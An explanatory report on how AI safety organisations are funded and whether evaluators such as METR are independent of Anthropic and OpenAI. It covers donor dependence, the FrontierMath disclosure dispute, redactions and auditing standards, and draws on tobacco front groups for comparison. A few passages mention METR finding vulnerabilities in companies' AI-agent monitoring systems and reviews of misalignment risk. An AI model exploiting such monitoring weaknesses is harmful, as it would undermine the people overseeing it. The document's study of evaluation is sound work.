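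Donors can also give staff. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would spend $150 million to place 1,000 fellows, trained to use its Claude models, in nonprofits for a year. That averages $150,000 per fellow. The program serves nonprofits generally and may do them a lot of good, but a host's accounts could show no cash grant for this help, and the host might end the year relying on Anthropic's product. A cash grant for computing usually leaves the recipient more freedom. For example, Coefficient Giving, which does not sell computing, gave $600,000 for Epoch's computing budget in July 2026.

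### A look-through calculation

Once the reviewer has traced the intermediaries, they can calculate how much a group depends on one source. Suppose the fictional Osier Project gets 60 percent of its income from the Marlowe Foundation, 30 percent from a regranter and 10 percent from small donors. If the regranter gets all its money from Marlowe, then 90 percent of Osier's income comes from Marlowe.

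| Osier's source | Share of Osier's income | Marlowe's share of that source | Osier's dependence on Marlowe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe Foundation | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Regranter | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Small donors | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 90% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it. If Osier lost Marlowe, it would keep only 10 percent of its income, although its donor list suggests 40 percent. If Marlowe had supplied half of the regranter's money, Osier would depend on Marlowe for 60 + 15 = 75 percent of its income.

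The same method can be applied to the funder's own assets. If half of Marlowe's assets are shares in a single AI company, 45 percent of Osier's income (0.90 × 0.50) depends on that company's value. If the shares became worthless and Marlowe cut every grant in proportion, Osier would lose 45 percent of its income. Osier's exposure also grows when the company does well. If the share price doubles and Marlowe's other assets stay the same, the shares make up two-thirds of Marlowe's assets and Osier's exposure rises to 60 percent, even though Marlowe has bought no more shares.

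These percentages measure exposure, not control. Marlowe might sell the shares, or protect Osier and cut other grants. A program officer at Marlowe who disliked one of Osier's reports could end 60 percent of its income directly, but would need the regranter's cooperation to end the other 30 percent. It therefore helps to record who makes each funding decision as well as whose money it is. Multiyear grants also need to be spread over the years they cover, or a group will look dependent on the funder in the year the check arrives and independent in the next.

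### Coefficient Giving and wealth from AI

Coefficient Giving began as a way for Moskovitz and Tuna to give away their fortune. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes it as the biggest current player among organizations that could receive or direct the employees' gifts. Its share of all AI safety funding is uncertain because nobody keeps a complete register, and any estimate would depend on whether it included government institutes and companies' own safety teams.

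Coefficient's share of a single group's donations can be very high. Epoch AI gives amounts for $50.1 million in donations since 2022. Coefficient gave about $47.8 million of that, or 96 percent, nearly half of it in one grant in October 2026. Its share of Epoch's total income must be lower, since the calculation leaves out contracts and small gifts, but no other donor gave nearly as much.

Coefficient has other donors too. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put its 2025 giving at over $1 billion, and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that over $200 million of it came from donors besides the couple. The couple therefore supplied roughly four-fifths. Multiplying this share by Epoch's 96 percent would be a mistake, because the other donors may have given for particular causes unrelated to AI, such as global health.

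Moskovitz was among the investors in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. Critics infer that Coefficient's grants depend partly on Anthropic's value, but this cannot be confirmed from Good Ventures' return. The foundation did not name Anthropic among its holdings in June 2023, but it reported $173 million in venture capital and $847 million in private equity without listing the companies, so a stake could have been in either category. Moskovitz could also have held the shares personally. Settling the matter would take a later return that itemizes the stake, or a statement from Moskovitz.

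The return does show a broader financial interest in AI. The foundation's four largest listed stocks were Microsoft, Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and Google's parent, Alphabet, together worth $978 million, or about 17 percent of its $5.86 billion in assets. All four companies also have businesses outside AI, and many ordinary pension funds own their stock. Epoch AI discloses that it invests part of its own reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks.

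AI wealth may soon fund much more philanthropy. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected "$40-ish billion" a year in new giving if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. The figure comes from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the two listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Both assumed that donors would spend 10 percent of those assets a year. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, as Fortune reported that month in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk..."

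The spending rate is the weakest part of the projection. American private foundations must pay out only about 5 percent of their investment assets a year, and donor-advised funds have no legal minimum. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that new AI donors will end up closer to the minimum, as earlier donors did. At 5 percent, $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year. Good Ventures, which wants to give its money away, paid out about 7.7 percent in the year to June 2023, a rate that would yield $28 billion. The $370 billion figure is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of roughly $300 billion over several years.

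The $40 billion is for all causes and would be about 6 percent of what Americans gave in 2025. Even a small part of it could change AI safety completely. One-twentieth would be $2 billion a year, as much as Coefficient expects to give to all its causes in 2026.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. This dependence would be most dangerous if a serious accident wiped out much of Anthropic's value, because donors with Anthropic shares would have less to give just as demand for investigators rose. Gifts already made would be safer. Transformer reported the argument that recipients would not have to return money from legitimately earned shares, whereas some recipients did have to return money after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

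Critics inside effective altruism have a subtler worry, that groups hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff will go easy on Anthropic and be harder on OpenAI. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was not "the Anthropic Foundation" and pointed out that Anthropic's donors were separate individuals. Individuals are less likely than a company to coordinate, but they might still share an interest in Anthropic's share price and a good opinion of their employer. A grantee could anticipate both without hearing from any of them.

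### Totals that mix different kinds of money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes critically about fears of AI, has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Fortune (2025) reported Weiss-Blatt's finding that much of their money traces back to a few donors connected to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. The total was more than $1 billion at the time and $2.879 billion in a later version of the map.

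The map is useful as a list of leads, and its claim about concentration fits records such as Epoch's. The total is much less reliable because it adds projected funding to grants donors have already made. A grant expected next year cannot have paid for last year's campaign, and it may never arrive. Giving the total to four significant figures also implies a precision that no forecast of donations has.

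Anyone checking such a total should look for double counting. A map that counted both Good Ventures' $5.87 million for the two effective altruism funds and the grants those funds made with it would count the same money twice. The total also depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. The money for Georgetown's think tank pays for work on AI and national security, and it is debatable how much of that money belongs in a total for "existential risk."

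The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported an even larger number. It found that a network centered on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The Post presented this as spending by AI "doomers," but by the article's own account, $611 million went to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organizations, about a tenth of the amount spent. Coefficient has always funded a lot of work on global health and farm animals, and Pixel Envy called the Post's presentation deceptive. A total for AI safety should start with individual grants and their purposes, and should list past, promised and projected money separately.

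### From funding to influence

David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. That conclusion holds only if the donors' money mattered to the groups, the donors wanted a particular message, the groups behaved differently because of the money, and their behavior changed public opinion.

Some groups clearly depend on one grantmaker, because they get nearly all their donations from it and would have trouble replacing them. Coefficient openly funds work on catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk is serious. The usual accusation of a hidden financial motive is less convincing, since a foundation with large holdings in Nvidia and Microsoft would probably lose money if governments halted advanced AI. But an Anthropic shareholder could benefit from rules that burdened Anthropic's competitors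 more than Anthropic, so a reviewer has to ask which policy a group supports and who would gain from it.

Sacks's last step also looks doubtful. Gage reports that voters voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026. People may oppose a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having heard of existential risk. Safety groups could still have added to the distrust, but they are evidently not its only source.

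The third step, that money changed what a group did, is the hardest to test. The best evidence comes from outside AI. Before a US agency issues a regulation, it usually publishes a draft and accepts comments from anyone. Officials may give a company's argument more weight if an apparently independent charity agrees. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) compared companies' charitable grants with the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies from 2003 to 2016.

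Bertrand and colleagues found that shortly after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. The recipients' comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When recent recipients had commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comments. In the 2018 version of the paper, the researchers also ruled out the possibility that the comments used similar words to take opposite sides. In an article from Chicago Booth, they describe such grants as "virtually undetectable by private citizens and civil servants" without detailed records.

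*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), a companion study, found that corporate foundations' giving followed political interests in much the same way as campaign contributions do. By its estimate, companies may have political motives for 6.3 percent of what they give to charity. That is 2.5 times what their political action committees contribute in a year, and equal to 35 percent of spending on federal lobbying. The researchers could detect no political motive in nearly 94 percent of corporate giving, so a corporate gift on its own is poor evidence of a political purpose.

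The obvious objection to *Hall of Mirrors* is that companies fund nonprofits that already agree with them. Long-standing agreement alone doesn't explain the timing well, because it should have produced similar comments before the gift as well as after. But a company that expects a new rule might give to its allies just beforehand. The gift might also pay for a lawyer to write a comment that the nonprofit had wanted to send for years. In that case nobody's opinion changed, and it would be unfair to call the nonprofit captured. The regulator would still hear more from the company's side than it otherwise would, and may mistakenly believe the nonprofit is disinterested.

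The reply is stronger in AI safety, where the main funder is a foundation with declared beliefs and chooses grantees partly because they share them. To tell selection from influence, a reviewer needs evidence about change over time, such as whether the group held its position before the first grant, softened a criticism in the months before a renewal, or took up a subject soon after the funder did. The reviewer can also compare the group with a similar one that never received the money. If a group's views were the same before, during and after the grant, the funder probably chose the group for its views. If such selection biases the whole field, the complaint should be about the funder's choices rather than the group's honesty.

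### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI's arrangement with OpenAI shows an effect of funding that donor lists can leave out. In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write them. Epoch kept the problems private so that companies could not train on them, and readers took this to mean that no AI company had seen the answers.

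On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2 percent. The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. The following month, a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding and complained that nobody had told the contributors. The Decoder reported that, according to the post, most contributors had believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch, a nonprofit, explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions, and had the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch held back.

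Epoch's staff admitted they should have been more open. Their contract had prevented them from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. No evidence has emerged that Epoch made the test easier for OpenAI or that OpenAI trained on the answers.

The 50 unseen questions allow a partial check. If OpenAI's model did much better on the 250 questions whose answers the company had, that would suggest the answers had leaked into its training. But even if the two sets are equally hard, a model that gets about a quarter of the questions right could easily show a gap of up to 13 percentage points by chance, given the sizes of the sets. The check could therefore detect blatant cheating but not a modest advantage.

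OpenAI most clearly influenced what Epoch told people. The contract delayed disclosure, so mathematicians who might have refused to help an AI company, or asked for different terms, never had the choice. That harmed them even if every published score was accurate. A list of donations is not enough to reveal this kind of influence, because OpenAI was a client and the important terms concerned secrecy and ownership.

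Epoch AI has since pledged to disclose "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry." Its page now lists the FrontierMath work for OpenAI and two more OpenAI projects in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data. The page gives no amounts, so outsiders still cannot calculate OpenAI's share of Epoch's income. Before starting work, a mathematician invited to contribute to the next benchmark can request a written statement of who is paying, who will own the problems and who will see the answers.

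## Judging whether an evaluator is independent

An evaluator's stated goal is to check other organizations, so its work is of little use to the public if a company it checks can influence what it reports. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's methods and independence. A company can gain influence over an evaluator through money, personal relationships, past and future jobs, access that it can withdraw, and control over what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator may have only some of these ties, so a reviewer should examine each separately. Financial auditors and medical journals have dealt with similar ties for decades, and their rules provide a standard from outside AI.

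The best-documented case is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It has reviewed Anthropic's work repeatedly and now has staff inside the company.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator, compared the plan to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not competitors joined.

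Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR's access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received desks, company equipment and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

SE Gyges (2026) had already responded fiercely to the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too close to Anthropic, it was too small, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had about 35 employees and Anthropic had thousands. The six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff. Small size is a separate problem from a lack of independence, but it limits what even an honest evaluator can notice.

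SE Gyges is right that the comparison with banks is poor. A bank supervisor works for a government agency with legal powers, and the bank cannot make the supervisor leave. But Gyges also calls the comparison "a malicious lie" and METR complicit for not correcting it. Those accusations would require evidence of what Amodei believed. METR had previously disclaimed the role of auditor. Nine days after the post, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity argued that talk of "auditing" was premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

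### Money and model credits

Under US securities rules, an auditor may not own shares in a client or accept a fee that depends on the result. The international ethics code for accountants generally requires a firm to stop auditing a listed company that has supplied more than 15 percent of the firm's fees for five years in a row.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of the leading ones or at their direction. It does accept "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which companies sell the use of their models). SE Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are as good as cash, which is partly right. Testing a model requires running it, so free tokens for a test are closer to a condition of the work than to a gift. But METR's own research and engineering also use free tokens, which METR would otherwise have to buy. METR's *Updates* page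 reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably afford to buy much of what it now gets free.

SE Gyges also traces some of METR's money to investors in Anthropic. METR recently received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the program. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about 14 percent of the total. METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, so losing the grant would hurt METR but probably not close it. However, METR's ban on donations from company employees does not cover a foundation whose donors own shares in the company. METR could extend its disclosures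 to such donors.

### Friends, partners and shared offices

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges quotes this disclosure and praises METR for its candor. Gyges adds that Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient whom METR thanked in some early work, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

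US rules list specific relationships that can compromise an auditor's independence. An auditor's spouse or partner may not own shares in the client, and a parent or sibling who oversees the client's accounts can also disqualify the auditor. The rules don't list friends or former partners, who fall under a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt that the auditor could be impartial.

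SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under rules like these. The public facts don't establish that, because they don't show which METR employees have close friends at Anthropic or whether those employees assess the company. Strong ties between METR's accountant and an Anthropic engineer would matter much less than a friendship between an evaluator and the person whose work they are judging.

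Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), a grantmaker in the same social circle, required staff who investigated grants to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors wherever these overlapped with their work, and to update the list every year. An evaluator could keep a similar list confidential. For each assessment, it could publish how many team members had a close tie to the company and how it handled those ties, without exposing anyone's private life.

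### Jobs before and after an evaluation

An accounting firm in the United States loses its independence if a member of its audit team takes a senior financial post at the client without waiting about a year. The American accountants' code also requires an auditor who is considering a job with a client to tell the firm and leave the audit until the talks are over.

Someone who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed this out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and linked to METR's own disclosures. METR deserves credit for telling readers, but an auditor in the same position would have had to step aside. Someone hoping for an offer has a reason to avoid annoying a future manager, and readers can't tell how much that affected the person's judgment. Anthropic could also have prevented the problem by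 postponing the job discussions until after the assessment.

Past jobs are harder to judge. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. Such a person might feel loyal to old colleagues, still own shares, or hold a grudge. They may also know where the company's account is likely to be incomplete. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked at a leading company would remove many of the people best able to check one. A waiting period that applied only to evaluating the former employer would lose less expertise, since the researcher could still evaluate other companies.

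### Access that the company can withdraw

A US-listed company can dismiss its auditor, but it has to announce this within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An auditor that cannot get important evidence has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one.

METR's access to Anthropic depends mostly on Anthropic's consent. For the November assessment, Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers between August 12 and October 29. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

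SE Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice." This is probably the most serious of the five ties. METR can look for another donor or buy its own tokens, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so its resource dependence is greatest here.

Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic after such a public commitment. Anthropic could more easily answer METR's requests slowly or give the next assessment to someone else. It is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several evaluators can check one another's work, but they also give Anthropic alternatives if one becomes troublesome. METR could reveal quiet pressure by publishing how many requests it made, how many Anthropic refused and how long the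 answers took. A contract could also require Anthropic to announce when it ends METR's access and to publish METR's explanation alongside its own.

### Control over publication

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises researchers to avoid agreements that let a study's sponsor interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. Auditors, by contrast, publish an opinion and keep most of the evidence confidential, but government-backed inspectors can read their working papers.

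METR's agreements with Anthropic have varied. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. For an October review, Anthropic had the right to block publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made minor changes in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions.

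By contrast, according to METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

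The redactions limited what outsiders could conclude. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa explains that METR's main benchmark analysis gave about 1.9, but that other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers who want a narrower range have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see.

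The amount of redacted text is a poor measure of capture. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team saw far more confidential material, so there was more to redact. An evaluator with shallow access could publish everything it wrote and still discover very little. It matters more whether the company can suppress a conclusion and whether readers learn that something is missing. Under the October 15 arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only within agreed categories, but it also decides what belongs in those categories. A second outside reader, bound to secrecy and paid by neither side, could check whether each redaction fits its category, much as inspectors check an auditor's working papers.

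### METR's criticism of Anthropic

The best evidence for METR's independence is what it has published about Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the argument relied on a weak staff survey and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR published a second review of the expected changes, but it advised readers to use the original.

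Jurkovic and colleagues were harsher in October. They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They guessed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. Anthropic let them publish this six days before it filed to go public, when it had a strong reason to want good news.

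METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2," while the private version said that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

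An evaluator that served Anthropic's interests would have been unlikely to publish much of this. Yet in all three reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. If the risk really was low, an independent evaluator and a captured one would both have agreed, so the agreement is little evidence of METR's independence. Criticizing a company's argument for a correct conclusion also harms the company much less than rejecting the conclusion, which might force it to delay a model. In these reviews, METR never had to tell Anthropic that a model Anthropic considered safe was too dangerous to use. Until that happens, METR's record is good evidence that it will criticize Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it would oppose a decision worth billions of dollars.

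Another check would be to compare how METR treats different companies. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new ones. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. An outside expert could read both reports and judge whether METR described problems of similar severity in similar terms.

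### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that evaluate AI, has a written standard for independence called AEF-1. When Bak-Coleman criticized the forum's members for their ties to the AI industry, people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1 in response. Bak-Coleman then wrote a second critique, this time of the standard itself.

| Part of AEF-1 | Condition or question | Bak-Coleman's objection | Rule elsewhere |
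|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The company under evaluation did not control the evaluator's organization or finances. | One of the company's competitors could control them. | US heart associations count ties to the maker of a competing product. A panelist with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. | The specific questions miss many ties to relatives, friends and colleagues. | Open Philanthropy asked its grant investigators about close friends and mentors. |
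| 2.4(3) | The evaluator disclosed any stake that a competitor holds in it. | Disclosure does not prevent the arrangement. | Same as for 2.2. |
| 2.4(5) | Do staff on the evaluation also work for the company or a direct competitor? | The question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. | The journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. |
| No specific provision | | An evaluator may go easy on a company to keep its access, and donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. | Listed companies must announce that they have dismissed an auditor. |

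The objection to 2.4(5) is the strongest. In its November assessment, METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, although one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. The forum could fix this by asking about jobs held in the past four years and any talks about future ones.

Specific questions about evaluators' ties are useful even if, as a defender of AEF-1 could argue, the general duty in 2.4 already covers a pending job offer. METR did disclose the talks, but a general duty leaves evaluators to decide which of their own ties are worth mentioning, and people tend to think their own judgment is sound.

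The concern about competitors is reasonable, but Bak-Coleman's example is less clear. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also uncertain which company any bias would favor, since Goodfire might judge OpenAI harshly to help its investor or leniently to keep the work.

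Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the medical editors' policy is about one, and that around a third of its 39 references are to the forum's own work, but these are weak reasons to reject it. The more serious limitation is that an evaluator can fill in any disclosure form and still worry about future access, which only a contract or law guaranteeing access could prevent.

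### Who should pay

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic would prefer evaluators to have pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

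Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment does not disqualify Accenture. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in revenue. Faculty, the much smaller Accenture business that leads the evaluation, might depend on that money far more. Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, and a damaging report about Claude could hurt that business. Financial auditors work under detailed standards and may face inspections and lawsuits if they ignore them. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

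An evaluator funded by philanthropy does not need payment from the company it evaluates, but it can become dependent on a donor. Redwood Research relies on its grant from Coefficient, while METR lists many donors. Philanthropic funding also lets an evaluator respond to events without first finding a client, as METR did when it investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Such an investigation still depends on the companies for much of its evidence.

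A pooled fund would collect money from several companies and let someone else choose and pay the evaluators. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so the pool may not explain the whole effect. Also, nobody can recheck whether a model is misaligned as reliably as an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions.

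A pooled fund protects an evaluator's independence less when it has few contributors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of the revenue of its US regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was slow to act against the bank's risky lending. If five AI companies contributed equally to a fund, each would supply 20 percent of the money. Compulsory contributions would at least prevent a company from ending its funding because it disliked a report.

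Government funding can come with a legal right of access, which neither donors nor a voluntary pool can provide. METR already receives some money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But governments have their own interests in AI, and a new minister can change an agency's priorities. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

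Public funding also does not remove personal and professional ties, because governments recruit from the same small field. The United Nations faced this problem with the 40-member scientific panel on AI that its General Assembly established in 2025. The panel's rules require members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and allow no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. An evaluation team of six could similarly limit how many of its members are former employees of the company it is assessing.

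## Testing whether a group is a front

A front group conceals its sponsor, so calling a group a front accuses someone of deception. People on every side of the argument over AI have made that accusation. The best-documented fronts are the tobacco industry's, because lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release their internal files.

### RJ Reynolds's secret coalition

In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it intended to regulate tobacco as a drug, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule on smoking in workplaces. That October, a public relations firm working for the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds proposed a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back. Apollonio and Bero (2007), in *Industry Front Groups*, reconstructed its history from about 200 documents, most of them from the 40 million pages that tobacco companies released after legal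 settlements with 46 states.

RJ Reynolds paid for the coalition through the public relations firm and never publicly identified itself as a sponsor. Organizers described a "grass roots movement" that would protect small businesses. The first press release listed eleven members from North Carolina, several of them obviously connected to tobacco. By early 1995, a new list named 39 organizations, most of them national. Few had any visible connection to tobacco, but at least 18 had received money from the industry.

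The coalition held rallies in twelve states in March 1995. RJ Reynolds's lobbyists used the rallies to meet state legislators, who did not necessarily realize that they were talking to the tobacco industry. People affiliated with the coalition signed opinion articles that the company had written. The coalition officially opposed all needless regulation, but it concentrated on rules against indoor smoking. When the threat of regulation receded, RJ Reynolds lost interest, and by 1996 the coalition no longer appeared in the company's planning documents.

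Apollonio and Bero credit the coalition with helping to derail both regulations, but its influence is harder to establish than who ran it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze on new federal rules whose wording was very close to the coalition's resolution. But it did so in February 1995, before the rallies, as part of a program Republicans had already campaigned on. Apollonio and Bero acknowledge that a company's own files are uncertain evidence of its influence.

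Many of the members may have been sincere. Some asked to join without being invited, and a taxpayers' group can oppose regulation without a cigarette company's help. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a study of tobacco lobbying, distinguishes recruiting existing organizations from fabricating new ones. RJ Reynolds did both, so it would be accurate to call the coalition a front but unfair to call every member group one.

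### A foundation with a known sponsor

Philip Morris International was much more open when it launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017. It publicly committed $80 million a year for 12 years, according to *Heated tobacco products*. The foundation presented itself as an independent scientific organization working to end smoking. Philip Morris was then introducing products that heat tobacco instead of burning it, and the foundation funded research on them.

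Critics looked for Philip Morris's influence in the foundation's governing documents. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of news coverage of the foundation, notes that the company's funding depended on the foundation working toward its stated goals, which matched the company's agenda. The foundation's president appointed the board members, who each received $50,000 a year. Most donors expect a grantee to pursue its stated goals, but these goals were a problem because a tobacco company could profit from them. High pay might make board members reluctant to object, though it does not show that Philip Morris gave them orders.

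The foundation's conduct is better evidence. In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) compared the foundation's activities from 2017 to 2021 with a catalogue of ways companies have influenced science. They found "marked similarities," including the production of research friendly to the tobacco industry. The comparison can show that the foundation behaved like earlier industry projects, but not who made each decision.

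The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to refuse too, as *Public health round-up* reported. The deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health also declined. They could make that choice because they knew who funded it. The foundation may well have lacked independence, but its main funder was publicly known, so it was not a front in the way RJ Reynolds's coalition was. It took a final grant from Philip Morris in 2023 and has since renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

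### Five questions

Between them, the two tobacco cases suggest what to ask about any group.

| Question | Answer that points to a front | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Who founded it? | The sponsor, or people working for the sponsor | Suggestive. Companies openly found many charities and trade associations. |
| Who pays for it? | The sponsor supplies all or most of the money | Suggestive. Most advocacy groups rely on a few large supporters. |
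| Who directs it? | The sponsor chooses its leaders, writes its statements or can veto them | Strong evidence of control, but not of concealment |
| Were supporters and the public told? | No, or only in places where few of them would look | Necessary |
| Does it side with its sponsor when the sponsor's interest conflicts with the declared cause? | Yes, repeatedly | Suggestive. A sincere ally may agree with the sponsor. |

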